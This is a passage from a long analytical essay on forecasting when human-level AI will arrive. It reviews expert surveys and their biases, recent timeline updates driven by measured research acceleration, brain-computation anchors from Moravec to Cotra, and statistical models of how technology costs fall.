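In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, reported that the comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error. The public data have no column for whether a forecaster was an expert, but one of the eight columns recording how each person reached a date is called "expert authority". It covers experts who gave a date on intuition alone, but not those who offered a model or an argument, and it apparently also covers outsiders who relied on experts. The column has 62 entries, exactly the number of experts in the paper, and Sotala himself suggested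 that it must have been mistaken for the list of experts. As a result, Good, Kurzweil and three others appeared on both sides of the comparison. Darrach, the *Life* journalist, counted as an expert, while Marcus Hutter, a leading theorist of AI, did not.

Armstrong then compared four groups of forecasters. In his table, AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. Some researchers work on it directly, while most of the field works on narrower problems.

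| Group | Forecasts 10–25 years ahead | Forecasts more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Each group is small, but the groups clearly differ. People who were trying to build a general intelligence expected it much sooner than people who worked on other kinds of AI, though this doesn't show which group knew more.

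AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains a logical problem with comparing forecasts to past failures. Short forecasts expire sooner than long ones, so failed forecasts should be shorter on average than the rest. Suppose that in both 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By 2015, all the 10-year forecasts and the 20-year forecasts from 1990 have failed, but none of the 30-year ones have. If the failures instead resemble the whole collection, people's forecasting habits must have changed, which makes the old failures a worse guide to new forecasts. Comparing forecasts made before 2000 with those made after is fairer. AI Impacts found the two groups much alike, which is some reason to doubt that forecasters were learning from events.

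The disagreement and the cluster remain after these corrections. When predicted dates differ by a century, most of them must be badly wrong. The cluster is harder to interpret, because a sensible person could have predicted "20 years" in both 1990 and 2010. Someone who thinks AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, if it hasn't arrived already, will always put the even-odds date about 20 years away.

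### Why early dates get into print

People who expect rapid progress in AI are more likely to make a career of it, so a sample of experts over-represents optimists. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) guesses that this makes the median prediction of the most optimistic groups about two decades earlier. The gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers in Armstrong's table is consistent with that. The forecasters in such collections also tend to know each other. Muehlhauser found that 46 of 65 forecasts in a later version of the same collection came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and a series of interviews by Alexander Kruel.

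Polls at conferences have the same weakness. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, questioned people at a meeting on machine intelligence that their institute at Oxford had organised. They asked when machines would be able to substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The median answers from 35 people were a 10% chance by 2028, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2150. Sandberg and Bostrom advise taking this with "a large grain of salt", because the participants were already a self-selected group. (Of the 32 who said what the first such machine would be like, eight chose something extremely close to biology, such as a brain emulation.)

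Even among experts, optimists are more likely to publish a date. All six public statements in the collection from before 1980 put AI less than 30 years away, which is the median for the whole collection. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, the chance of this would have been under 2%. Michie's respondents belonged to the same generation, but most gave much later dates when asked directly. Muehlhauser suggests that sceptics had less reason to write about timing. In 1961, Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, thought that tasks such as translation and pattern recognition might need a different type of computer, and that designing it might take "very penetrating insights". He gave no date, so no collection of dated forecasts includes him. AI Impacts thinks this publication bias shifts published dates by less than a decade overall, a smaller effect than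 that of who becomes an expert.

Forecasters also mean different things by the same words. In Kruel's interviews, the AI researcher Pei Wang took "roughly as good as humans" to mean a machine that processes information on the same principles as people, whether or not it can do the same things. Nils Nilsson, another AI researcher, preferred to forecast when machines could do around 80% of human jobs. In a survey with no room for comments, they would have seemed to be predicting the same event.

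Precise definitions don't remove the problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that different ways of asking about the same event can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. For example, surveyors can ask for the year in which the chance reaches 50%, or name a year and ask for the chance. People's answers tend to imply later dates when the question names the year.

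Armstrong and Sotala draw on psychologists' research to argue that experts predict well when a task repeats, its parts can be studied separately and the results come back quickly. Predicting when human-level AI will arrive has almost none of these advantages, and a forecaster may retire before learning whether the prediction was right. A few hundred questions with quick answers would show who forecasts well. The 2011 conference included one such question, in which Sandberg and Bostrom asked how likely it was that Watson, an IBM computer, would beat the human champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* the following month. The median answer was 64.5%, and Watson won.

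### Forecasts that were too late

Shannon warned in 1963 that predictions about technology are usually "far too conservative", because people extend progress along a straight line, whereas technology tends to grow exponentially.

Surveys of AI researchers are a fair place to look for this, because the organisers choose whom to ask instead of relying on people who volunteer a date. In 2016, 352 researchers answered the first of a series of large surveys. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2061. In the 2022 survey that date was 2060, only one year earlier. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, it moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still treats the 2023 survey as the latest large one in early 2026.

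The forecast for the full automation of labour moved even further between the last two surveys, from 2164 to 2116. Since the forecast shortened by 48 years in a single year, the experts can't have had much reason for the original date. In the 2023 survey, the forecast date for machines that can do every task was 24 years away, just inside Armstrong and Sotala's cluster.

Nobody can show that these dates are too late until the machine exists. But the 2016 survey also asked about smaller milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares some of those forecasts with what happened. Researchers expected a machine to write simple sorting programs in Python around 2026, and it happened in 2021. They expected good answers to open-ended factual questions in 2026 and got them in 2022. Several other forecasts were too early. Researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as well as the best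 humans by mid-2021 and a machine to beat the best *Angry Birds* players by 2020, but neither had happened when Asterisk compiled its table. In this sample, the forecasts that were too late mostly concerned language and code.

Skilled forecasters made the error too. In 2022, a tournament on long-term risks brought together specialists and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the superforecasters gave advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. They gave only a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. That question is still open, but AI systems reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at about 2%, and the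 specialists had put it at about 9%.

The American public's predictions may have been more accurate than either group's. In a 2017 pilot survey described in GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, the median respondent gave a 44% chance of human-level AI by 2027 and a 62% chance by 2037, which implies even odds by about 2030. However, the survey's definition was easier to meet than the researchers', since it required only the intelligence of an average person, and the respondents may have been right for poor reasons.

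Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, show how quickly AI models have improved since those forecasts. ARC-AGI-3 puts a player into unfamiliar game-like environments without explaining the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. The lower scores better measure what a model can do with an unfamiliar problem, and they are still a huge improvement in eight months.

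ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of puzzles, and designers of such tests deliberately choose tasks that current machines do badly. A sudden rise in scores may therefore reflect the choice of puzzles more than general ability. The Remote Labor Index is closer to the definitions in the surveys, because it measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent did so on 2.5% of projects in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so on 41.3% in November 2026.

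An agent that falls short on nearly three-fifths of freelance projects does not meet any of the stricter definitions of human-level machine intelligence. The index also leaves out physical work, which full automation of labour would include. Even so, the forecast of 2116 for full automation now looks far too late, and the forecast of 2047 for machines that can do every task looks late.

When asked what achievement would mean that human-level machine intelligence was at most five years away, one participant in the 2011 poll suggested, among other things, AI mathematicians as good as the best human ones. In November 2026, researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. If that meets the condition, the participant's answer implies human-level machine intelligence by 2031, 19 years before the poll's median date.

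### A forecast for next year

The AI Futures Project has published the best-known recent forecasts of an early date for human-level machine intelligence. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, became known for a 2021 essay predicting what AI would be like up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls the essay a roughly correct history of the following four years, though the post's author is not impartial because he helped write the project's next scenario. Two of the errors the post lists were events that happened earlier than Kokotajlo predicted. He expected American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and a machine that could beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022.

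The AI Futures Project has since moved its dates later, then earlier. Its AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, had AI passing the human level in mid-2027 and becoming superintelligent by early 2028. That December, the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind the scenario had. Kokotajlo then moved his own median date for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and in August 2026 the team made its dates slightly earlier again.

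The largest change came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world, than lose its AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This second forecast is the one to compare with human-level machine intelligence, because it covers all white-collar work. Before November, Kokotajlo had expected the superhuman researcher soonest, giving it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

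Their main reason was a report from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone had multiplied the pace by about 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

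They then extended several recent trends to the point where AI would match their definition:

| What they extended | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing which research to do | July or September 2027 |
| Staff members' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
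| Their earlier model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement among these results is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them depend on what happened inside one company over about a year. The February date also comes from a model that had just been badly wrong, and the team has not settled on an explanation. Outsiders can't check much of the evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important parts as proprietary, and that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to know by how much.

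Some forecasters accept most of this and still expect a later date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He notes that small errors in estimating how fast an exponential process accelerates can shift the predicted date a lot. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) also moved his date for automated AI research earlier, but he doubts that superintelligence must follow quickly. He says AI labour has not yet run short of computing power for its experiments, but still could.

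Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, had largely endorsed METR's findings before changing his mind. He argues that the findings concern only AI research, and that surpassing experts at everything else may require data that are slow to collect. He also thinks computing power explains more of the acceleration than METR allowed. If AI makes researchers more productive, a sensible company gives them more computing power for experiments, which also speeds up progress.

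His most interesting objection is to estimates of how much AI speeds up each researcher. In informal polls on the messaging service Slack, Anthropic staff reported speed-ups that reached 12-fold in October. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI, which he doubts anyone there believes. When OpenAI gave its own researchers a similar choice, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues, which he calculates implies a speed-up of only about 1.3-fold. This probably understates AI's total contribution, because by his account the researchers would still have had GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful. But it does show, as the surveys did, how much the answer depends on the question.

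Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks suggest that the best AI models can complete tasks that would take a person many hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds that on real work inside AI companies, agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The original AI 2027 scenario's forecast of this task length was too high by a factor of more than 100, or about seven doublings. If the length doubled every four months, reality would be little more than two years behind the forecast. But Naam says that the length at 80% reliability is growing much more slowly than the forecasts assumed, in which case the delay keeps getting longer.

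Progress looks faster when agents are held to a lower standard of reliability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. So in October they did better on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. A superhuman AI researcher would have to be good at all of this work, so its arrival date depends on whichever skill improves last.

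## Do estimates of the brain's computing power date machine intelligence?

Some of the best-known forecasts of human-level machine intelligence start from an estimate of how many operations per second a brain performs. The forecaster finds the year when that much computing becomes affordable and expects human-level machines at about that time. The brain serves only as proof that this much computing is enough, given the right program, so such a forecast could come true without anyone copying a brain.

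### From the retina to the whole brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it well, and engineers had already written robot vision programs that do a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, reasoned as follows:

1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each reports an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image.
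2. A vision program needs about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement, so a whole image takes 100 million.
3. The retina processes about ten images a second, which makes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it is worth about 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec expected cheap machines to have as much computing power as a human brain in the 2020s. Robotics researchers in the mid-1990s had expensive workstations that ran at about 100 MIPS, and they needed a million times more, which is 20 doublings. If computing power at a given price doubles every 18 months, that takes 30 years, until around 2025. The largest supercomputers of 1998 could already do a few million MIPS, but Moravec didn't expect anyone to use a $20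 million machine to imitate one person when so many people were available.

The fourth step is the weakest. Moravec gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by neurons would have multiplied the retina's figure by only 1,000. He scaled by volume because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones. But he describes the retina as less than a centimetre square, while anatomists put its area at about 11 square centimetres. With that area and the half-millimetre thickness Moravec uses, the brain has only about 2,700 times the retina's volume. His method then gives the brain 2.7 million MIPS, which the supercomputers of 1998 had already reached.

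Moravec checked his estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. *When will computer hardware* puts Deep Blue at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain was only a thirtieth as efficient at chess as a machine built for it, which made the two figures consistent. This is a weak test, because he could have found an efficiency of a thousandth just as plausible.

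His estimate is also too low for an emulation, as he acknowledged. It allows each neuron 1,000 instructions a second, which is probably not enough to simulate a cell that can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses in that time. He assumed efficient programs that do the work of a thousand neurons at once without representing any of them.

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled how his estimates had changed:

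| When | Operations per second | Basis | When he expected the computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | Switching operations in the brain | In about ten years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | Retina, scaled by neurons | By 2020 or 2030, for $10,000 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | Retina, scaled by volume | By about 2030, for $1,000 |

Between the last two rows, he required ten times the computing power at a tenth of the price, yet the date barely moved, because the price of computing fell faster in the 1990s than he had expected.

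In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Ray Kurzweil instead based his estimate on the connections between neurons. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second for each connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed by about 2020. By 2029, he expected machines to pass the Turing test, meaning that a judge could not tell them from people in conversation. He allowed the years in between for developing the software, much of which he expected engineers to derive from studying the brain.

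Moravec's hardware forecast was very good. In 2020, Nvidia sold the RTX 3080, a graphics card that does about 30 trillion arithmetic operations a second, for about $700. That is about 43 trillion per $1,000, within a factor of three of his target and ten years before 2030, although instructions and arithmetic operations aren't quite the same. Kurzweil's forecast was too optimistic by a factor of more than 400. Neither man's threshold marked the arrival of a human-level machine, though, because nobody in 2020 could build one by putting such a card in a computer.

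### How uncertain is the brain's figure?

The most careful attempt to estimate the brain's computing power is by Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods:

- estimate what it would take to model the brain's known mechanisms;
- scale up from a part that computers can already imitate, as Moravec did;
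- use the brain's energy supply to set a physical limit;
- infer its computing from how fast its parts communicate.

Different methods give widely different estimates. Modelling the brain's mechanisms gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, and even that range depends on contested judgements about which mechanisms matter. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough to do what a brain does, and put the probability of needing more than 10²¹ at under 10%.

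The range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ spans about 13 doublings, so the dates it implies span 27 years if price-performance doubles every two years. Carlsmith's upper limit of 10²¹ adds another 27 years. He also cautions that a computer with enough power still needs the right software, which may be very hard to write. His report is about hardware and doesn't give a date for machine intelligence.

### What it costs to train a brain

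Modern AI models learn from huge numbers of examples, and learning takes far more computing than using the finished model. Moravec anticipated this. He expected factories to train robots on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own, then copy the results into every robot. A machine 1,000 times as powerful as his estimate for the brain would perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. But he based his date on the cost of the robot's computer, not the factory's.

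In her 2020 report, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, estimated when somebody could afford to train a model about as large as a brain. The report forecasts "transformative AI". Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* describes this as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, and concentrates on systems that could automate essentially all the work needed to speed up science and technology.

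Simplified, the cost of training is

operations per second × seconds per attempt × number of attempts

Cotra assumed that a model would need about ten times the brain's computing power, in case artificial networks are less efficient. Carlsmith's estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the model would need 10¹⁶. If training takes 10¹⁴ attempts of one second each, it requires 10³⁰ operations, and 3,600 times as many if each attempt lasts an hour. Nobody knew how long the attempts would have to be, and Karnofsky reports that reviewers found this the most contentious part of the analysis. A model might need long attempts, such as writing whole scientific papers, or it might learn from short ones, such as writing one good sentence after another.

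She therefore used several starting points, which she called anchors. With the round numbers above, the main ones come to roughly:

| Anchor | What training would take | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| One lifetime | A brain's computing over its first 32 years | 10²⁴ |
| Short tasks | Attempts lasting about a second | 10³⁰ |
| Medium tasks | Attempts lasting an hour to a day | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ |
| Long tasks | Attempts lasting a month to a year | 10³⁶ to 10³⁷ |
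| Evolution | The computing in all the nervous systems of our evolutionary past | 10⁴¹ |

Nematode worms account for almost all of the last figure because there have been so many of them. Another anchor, based on the information in the genome, falls between the extremes. Cotra put most of her weight on the middle anchors. According to Karnofsky, training a brain-sized model on tasks that take days to months would have cost about a million trillion dollars at the time.

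She then projected how fast this cost would fall and how fast budgets would grow. In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander (2022) gives her results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. (Karnofsky has 50% by 2055, probably because he rounded.) In 2022, only two years after her original forecast, she moved her own median from 2052 to 2040.

### Twenty watts

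The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that this whole approach is a mistake, making his case through imaginary conversations that begin with Moravec in 1988. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. He argued that matching the brain's computing power is no better a guide to the date. An unknown program might need far more operations than a brain or far fewer, and the number it needs falls as researchers learn more, so there is no fixed amount of computing power for hardware to reach.

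In his account, Moravec predicts strong AI for about 2010, but Moravec himself remembered predicting 2020 or 2030. The two dates probably refer to different machines, since a supercomputer would reach the required computing power long before an affordable computer did.

Defenders of the method reply that it sets bounds on when AI will arrive. Suppose brute-force training with some very large amount of computing would produce AI, and somebody will be able to afford it by 2060. Researchers may find a cheaper way before then, but they are unlikely to do worse, so AI should arrive by about 2060. Karnofsky argued in a follow-up to his summary that Cotra's model is for bounding dates, not pinpointing them.

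Yudkowsky had anticipated this, arguing that if the estimate is a rough upper bound, people should expect AI earlier than it implies and shouldn't centre a probability distribution on it. This is a good objection to quoting 2052 as the most likely year, as people often did, but it doesn't refute the bound itself. The bound depends on the assumption that the stated amount of computing would be enough. That assumption is safest for the evolution anchor, but that anchor is so large that it is the least informative about the next few decades.

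The comparison with power supplies also goes a bit too far, because computing has limited AI in a way that electrical power never did. Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, believed that the computers of the 1970s were already sufficient and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs. But AI researchers had only about 1 MIPS for decades, and Moravec recalls that robots began to succeed at things like long, fast drives only when this limit lifted in the 1990s. That supports Moravec's view that AI needed much more computing, but it doesn't show that the brain's estimated computing power is the right target.

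### Why Cotra's date was too late

Alexander's later review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), traces most of the error to one input. It relies on a 2025 check by John Crox, who compared the model's assumptions with data from the research group Epoch AI. Cotra had expected "effective compute", the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently programs use it, to grow 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold a year, because the computing used in the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold and efficiency tripled. She had expected efficiency to improve by only about 30% a year, and that underestimate accounts for about three quarters of the gap between forecast and actual growth on a logarithmic scale.

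Cotra's main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 program, had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 70% a year. She assumed a slower rate, partly because researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than on something as broad as transformative AI. Later research found that progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where people have already made the obvious improvements. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

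Even an estimate of threefold improvement a year may be too low. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues used a method, described by Epoch AI, that places many models on one scale of capability and measures how much less computing newer models need to reach the same score. They estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which halves the computing needed about every four and a half months.

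In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took under 10²⁶ operations to train. GPT-3 took about 10²³ in 2020, and growth of 3.6 times a year for six years would raise that to about 2 × 10²⁶. The Chinese technology site 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports Kaplan's stronger claim that a developer might stay at the frontier without any training run passing 10²⁶ operations.

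10²⁶ operations is only 100 times the lifetime anchor and far below the others. However, Cotra's anchors assume the algorithms of 2020. If algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year since, 10²⁶ operations in 2026 are equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁸ with 2020 algorithms. If it has improved sixfold a year, they are equivalent to about 5 × 10³⁰, which is past the anchor for short tasks. The anchor for medium tasks would then be three to six years away if computing and efficiency both keep growing at these rates. So the anchors still look reasonable, or at least nothing has ruled them out.

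Model size and training cost don't explain some of the recent gains very well. After a model learns to predict text, developers train it further by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for good answers to problems. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models were almost equally good at predicting text but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. A forecaster who compared only the models' first stage of training with a brain would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 above o3.

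Alexander's review credits progress since 2020 mainly to giant data centres, which seems to contradict Kaplan. But in the review's figures, computing and efficiency contributed about equally. The two are also hard to separate, because companies use computing to find better algorithms. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Much of that computing is used to serve customers, but Kaplan calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Tadepalli (2026) uses a formula in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* in which ten times as much computing for experiments makes algorithms improve 2.8 times as fast, even with no extra researchers.

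Some algorithms also help large models much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that saves 10% of the computing in a small training run but 75% in a run 100,000 times larger. Nobody could have benefited much from such a method in 2015, because training runs were too small. When a company adopts it in a large run, an analyst could reasonably credit the saving either to the algorithm or to the computing that made it worthwhile.

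With faster growth, the estimate of the brain's computing power has less effect on the forecast date. When only the price of computing was falling, the range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ spread the dates over 27 years. The same range covers about seven years at Cotra's expected growth and about four at the measured rate. By 2020, studying algorithms could therefore improve a forecast more than studying neurons could.

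### Right dates and right reasons

No machine yet meets the stricter definitions of human-level machine intelligence, so none of these forecasts has come true. But many current forecasts put such a machine within a few years. If they are right, Kurzweil's 1999 forecast of 2029 will have been remarkably accurate.

His reasoning has held up much worse than his date. A $1,000 computer in 2020 had less than a four-hundredth of the computing power he expected, and the software didn't come from reverse-engineering the brain. Despite these large errors, the date still roughly holds because developers trained their models in data centres that cost billions of dollars instead of waiting for cheap computers or neuroscience.

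Moravec deserves more credit. He was right about the price of computing, that a lack of it was holding AI back, and that robots would learn from large training sets on much bigger machines. But he wrongly expected that progress would not come until a human-scale computer was cheap. A $20 million computer may not be worth buying to do one expert's work, but a trained model can serve millions of people, so a company can spend far more on it than he imagined.

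Cotra's date was later and her reasons were better. She predicted that AI would keep improving as developers spent more on training, that the improvement would be smooth enough to measure, and that spending would rise enormously. All of this happened. Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of her model, which lets AI speed up its own development, gives a date of 2030 instead of 2043 when Crox's corrected growth rates are used. That is encouraging for the method, but it is easy to improve a forecast with data from the years it was supposed to predict, and the machine doesn't yet exist to confirm the new date.

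Yudkowsky was right that 2052 was too late. He argued in part that researchers would probably discover a better approach long before brute-force training became affordable. Instead, as Alexander points out in his review, the existing approach worked sooner.

Cotra warned in the report that its forecasts for the next few years were likely to be too aggressive, but they turned out to be too conservative. Marius Hobbhahn, a researcher who reviewed the model in 2022, objected that it used single values for the rates at which algorithms improve and computing gets cheaper, though nobody knew either rate well. Cotra gave careful ranges for the brain's computing power, the AI model's size and the length of tasks, but not for the rate that turned out to matter most.

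## How regular is technological progress when it is measured?

Moravec, Kurzweil, Sandberg and Cotra all relied partly on extrapolating the falling price of computing. Anyone can test this method against decades of price records for products from transistors to beer. Costs fall fairly regularly once a technology is on the market. Forecasts 20 years ahead are often wrong by a factor of two or three, but the likely size of the error is fairly predictable.

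### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, a former head of Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" for a more general claim, that the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage every year. If *p*(*t*) is the cost after *t* years, then

ln *p*(*t*) = ln *p*(0) + *μt*

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which turns equal percentage changes into equal steps, and *μ* is the yearly step. A *μ* of −0.10 means the cost falls by about 10% a year.

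Wright's law is older. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright related the cost of aeroplanes to the number that manufacturers had already built. In its general form, with *x* for the total ever produced and *B* and *w* for constants,

ln *p* = ln *B* − *w* ln *x*

Under Wright's law, each doubling of total production cuts the cost by the same percentage. The usual explanation is that people learn by doing. According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), Wright considered only improvements in manufacturing a fixed design. Others have since applied his law to whole industries, where designs change all the time.

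A government or a company can speed up progress by producing more if Wright's law holds, but not if Moore's law does, because progress then depends only on time.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Moore's law, Wright's law and four other formulas on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. They used hindcasting, which means fitting a formula to the data up to some past year and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law did best, and Moore's was close behind. A formula based only on each year's production did worse over short periods, which suggests that accumulated experience matters as well as the scale of production. A combination of Moore's and Wright's laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the team dropped it.

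Sahal had proposed an explanation for this near tie in 1979. If production doubles at regular intervals, the two laws make the same forecast, because a given number of years always brings the same number of doublings. For example, solar panel production was doubling about every three years while the cost fell about 10% a year, so each doubling came with a fall in cost of roughly a quarter. Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially for almost all the technologies they studied.

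Their data therefore can't show which law would hold if production suddenly sped up, as it might if somebody spent billions on scanning brains. A later comparison, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), finds that the two laws usually err in the same direction and by a similar amount, so a forecaster gains little by consulting both.

### A forecast with a margin of error

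Neither law includes a margin of error. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived one by treating the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t*−1) + *μ* + *n*(*t*)

- *y*(*t*) is the natural logarithm of the cost in year *t*.
- *μ* is the drift, the average yearly change in *y*.
- *n*(*t*) is a random shock in year *t*, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero.
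- *K* is the volatility, the standard deviation of those shocks.

In this model the shocks are permanent. If a shortage makes solar panels unusually expensive one year, the next year's change starts from the higher price, and the price has no tendency to return to its old trend line.

To forecast the cost *τ* years ahead, the forecaster takes the latest cost and adds *τ* times the average change over the past *m* years. The variance of the error (its average squared size) is then about

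*K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The first term comes from future shocks, which add *K*² to the variance each year, or *τK*² over *τ* years. The second comes from not knowing the true drift. A drift estimate averaged over *m* years has a variance of *K*²/*m*, and extending that estimate for *τ* years multiplies its variance by *τ*².

For solar panels, *K* is 0.15. With 30 years of data and a forecast 20 years ahead, *τ* + *τ*²/*m* is 20 + 13.3, or 33.3. Multiplying by 0.15² gives 0.75, and its square root is a standard error of about 0.87. In terms of cost, this is a factor of *e*^0.87, or 2.4. With a drift of −0.10, the central forecast is that the cost falls to 14% of today's, and there is about a two-thirds chance that it ends up between 6% and 32%.

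If the logarithm of cost falls by 0.10 a year, the same error of 0.87 corresponds to nearly nine years. Someone who expects solar panels to reach a certain price in 20 years should not be surprised if it takes 12 or 28.

A short record makes the second term large. Cotra's main source on algorithmic progress covered eight years at most, and her median date was 32 years away. With *m* = 8 and *τ* = 32, *τ*²/*m* is 128. If algorithms improve in the same irregular way as costs, uncertainty about the rate would contribute four times as much variance as all the future shocks together.

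### Did the model predict its own errors?

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. These include transistors, DNA sequencing, milk and black-and-white televisions, but 39 of the 53 are in the chemicals category. The researchers based each forecast on only the five most recent yearly changes so that they could make more forecasts. They made 6,391, reaching up to 20 years ahead.

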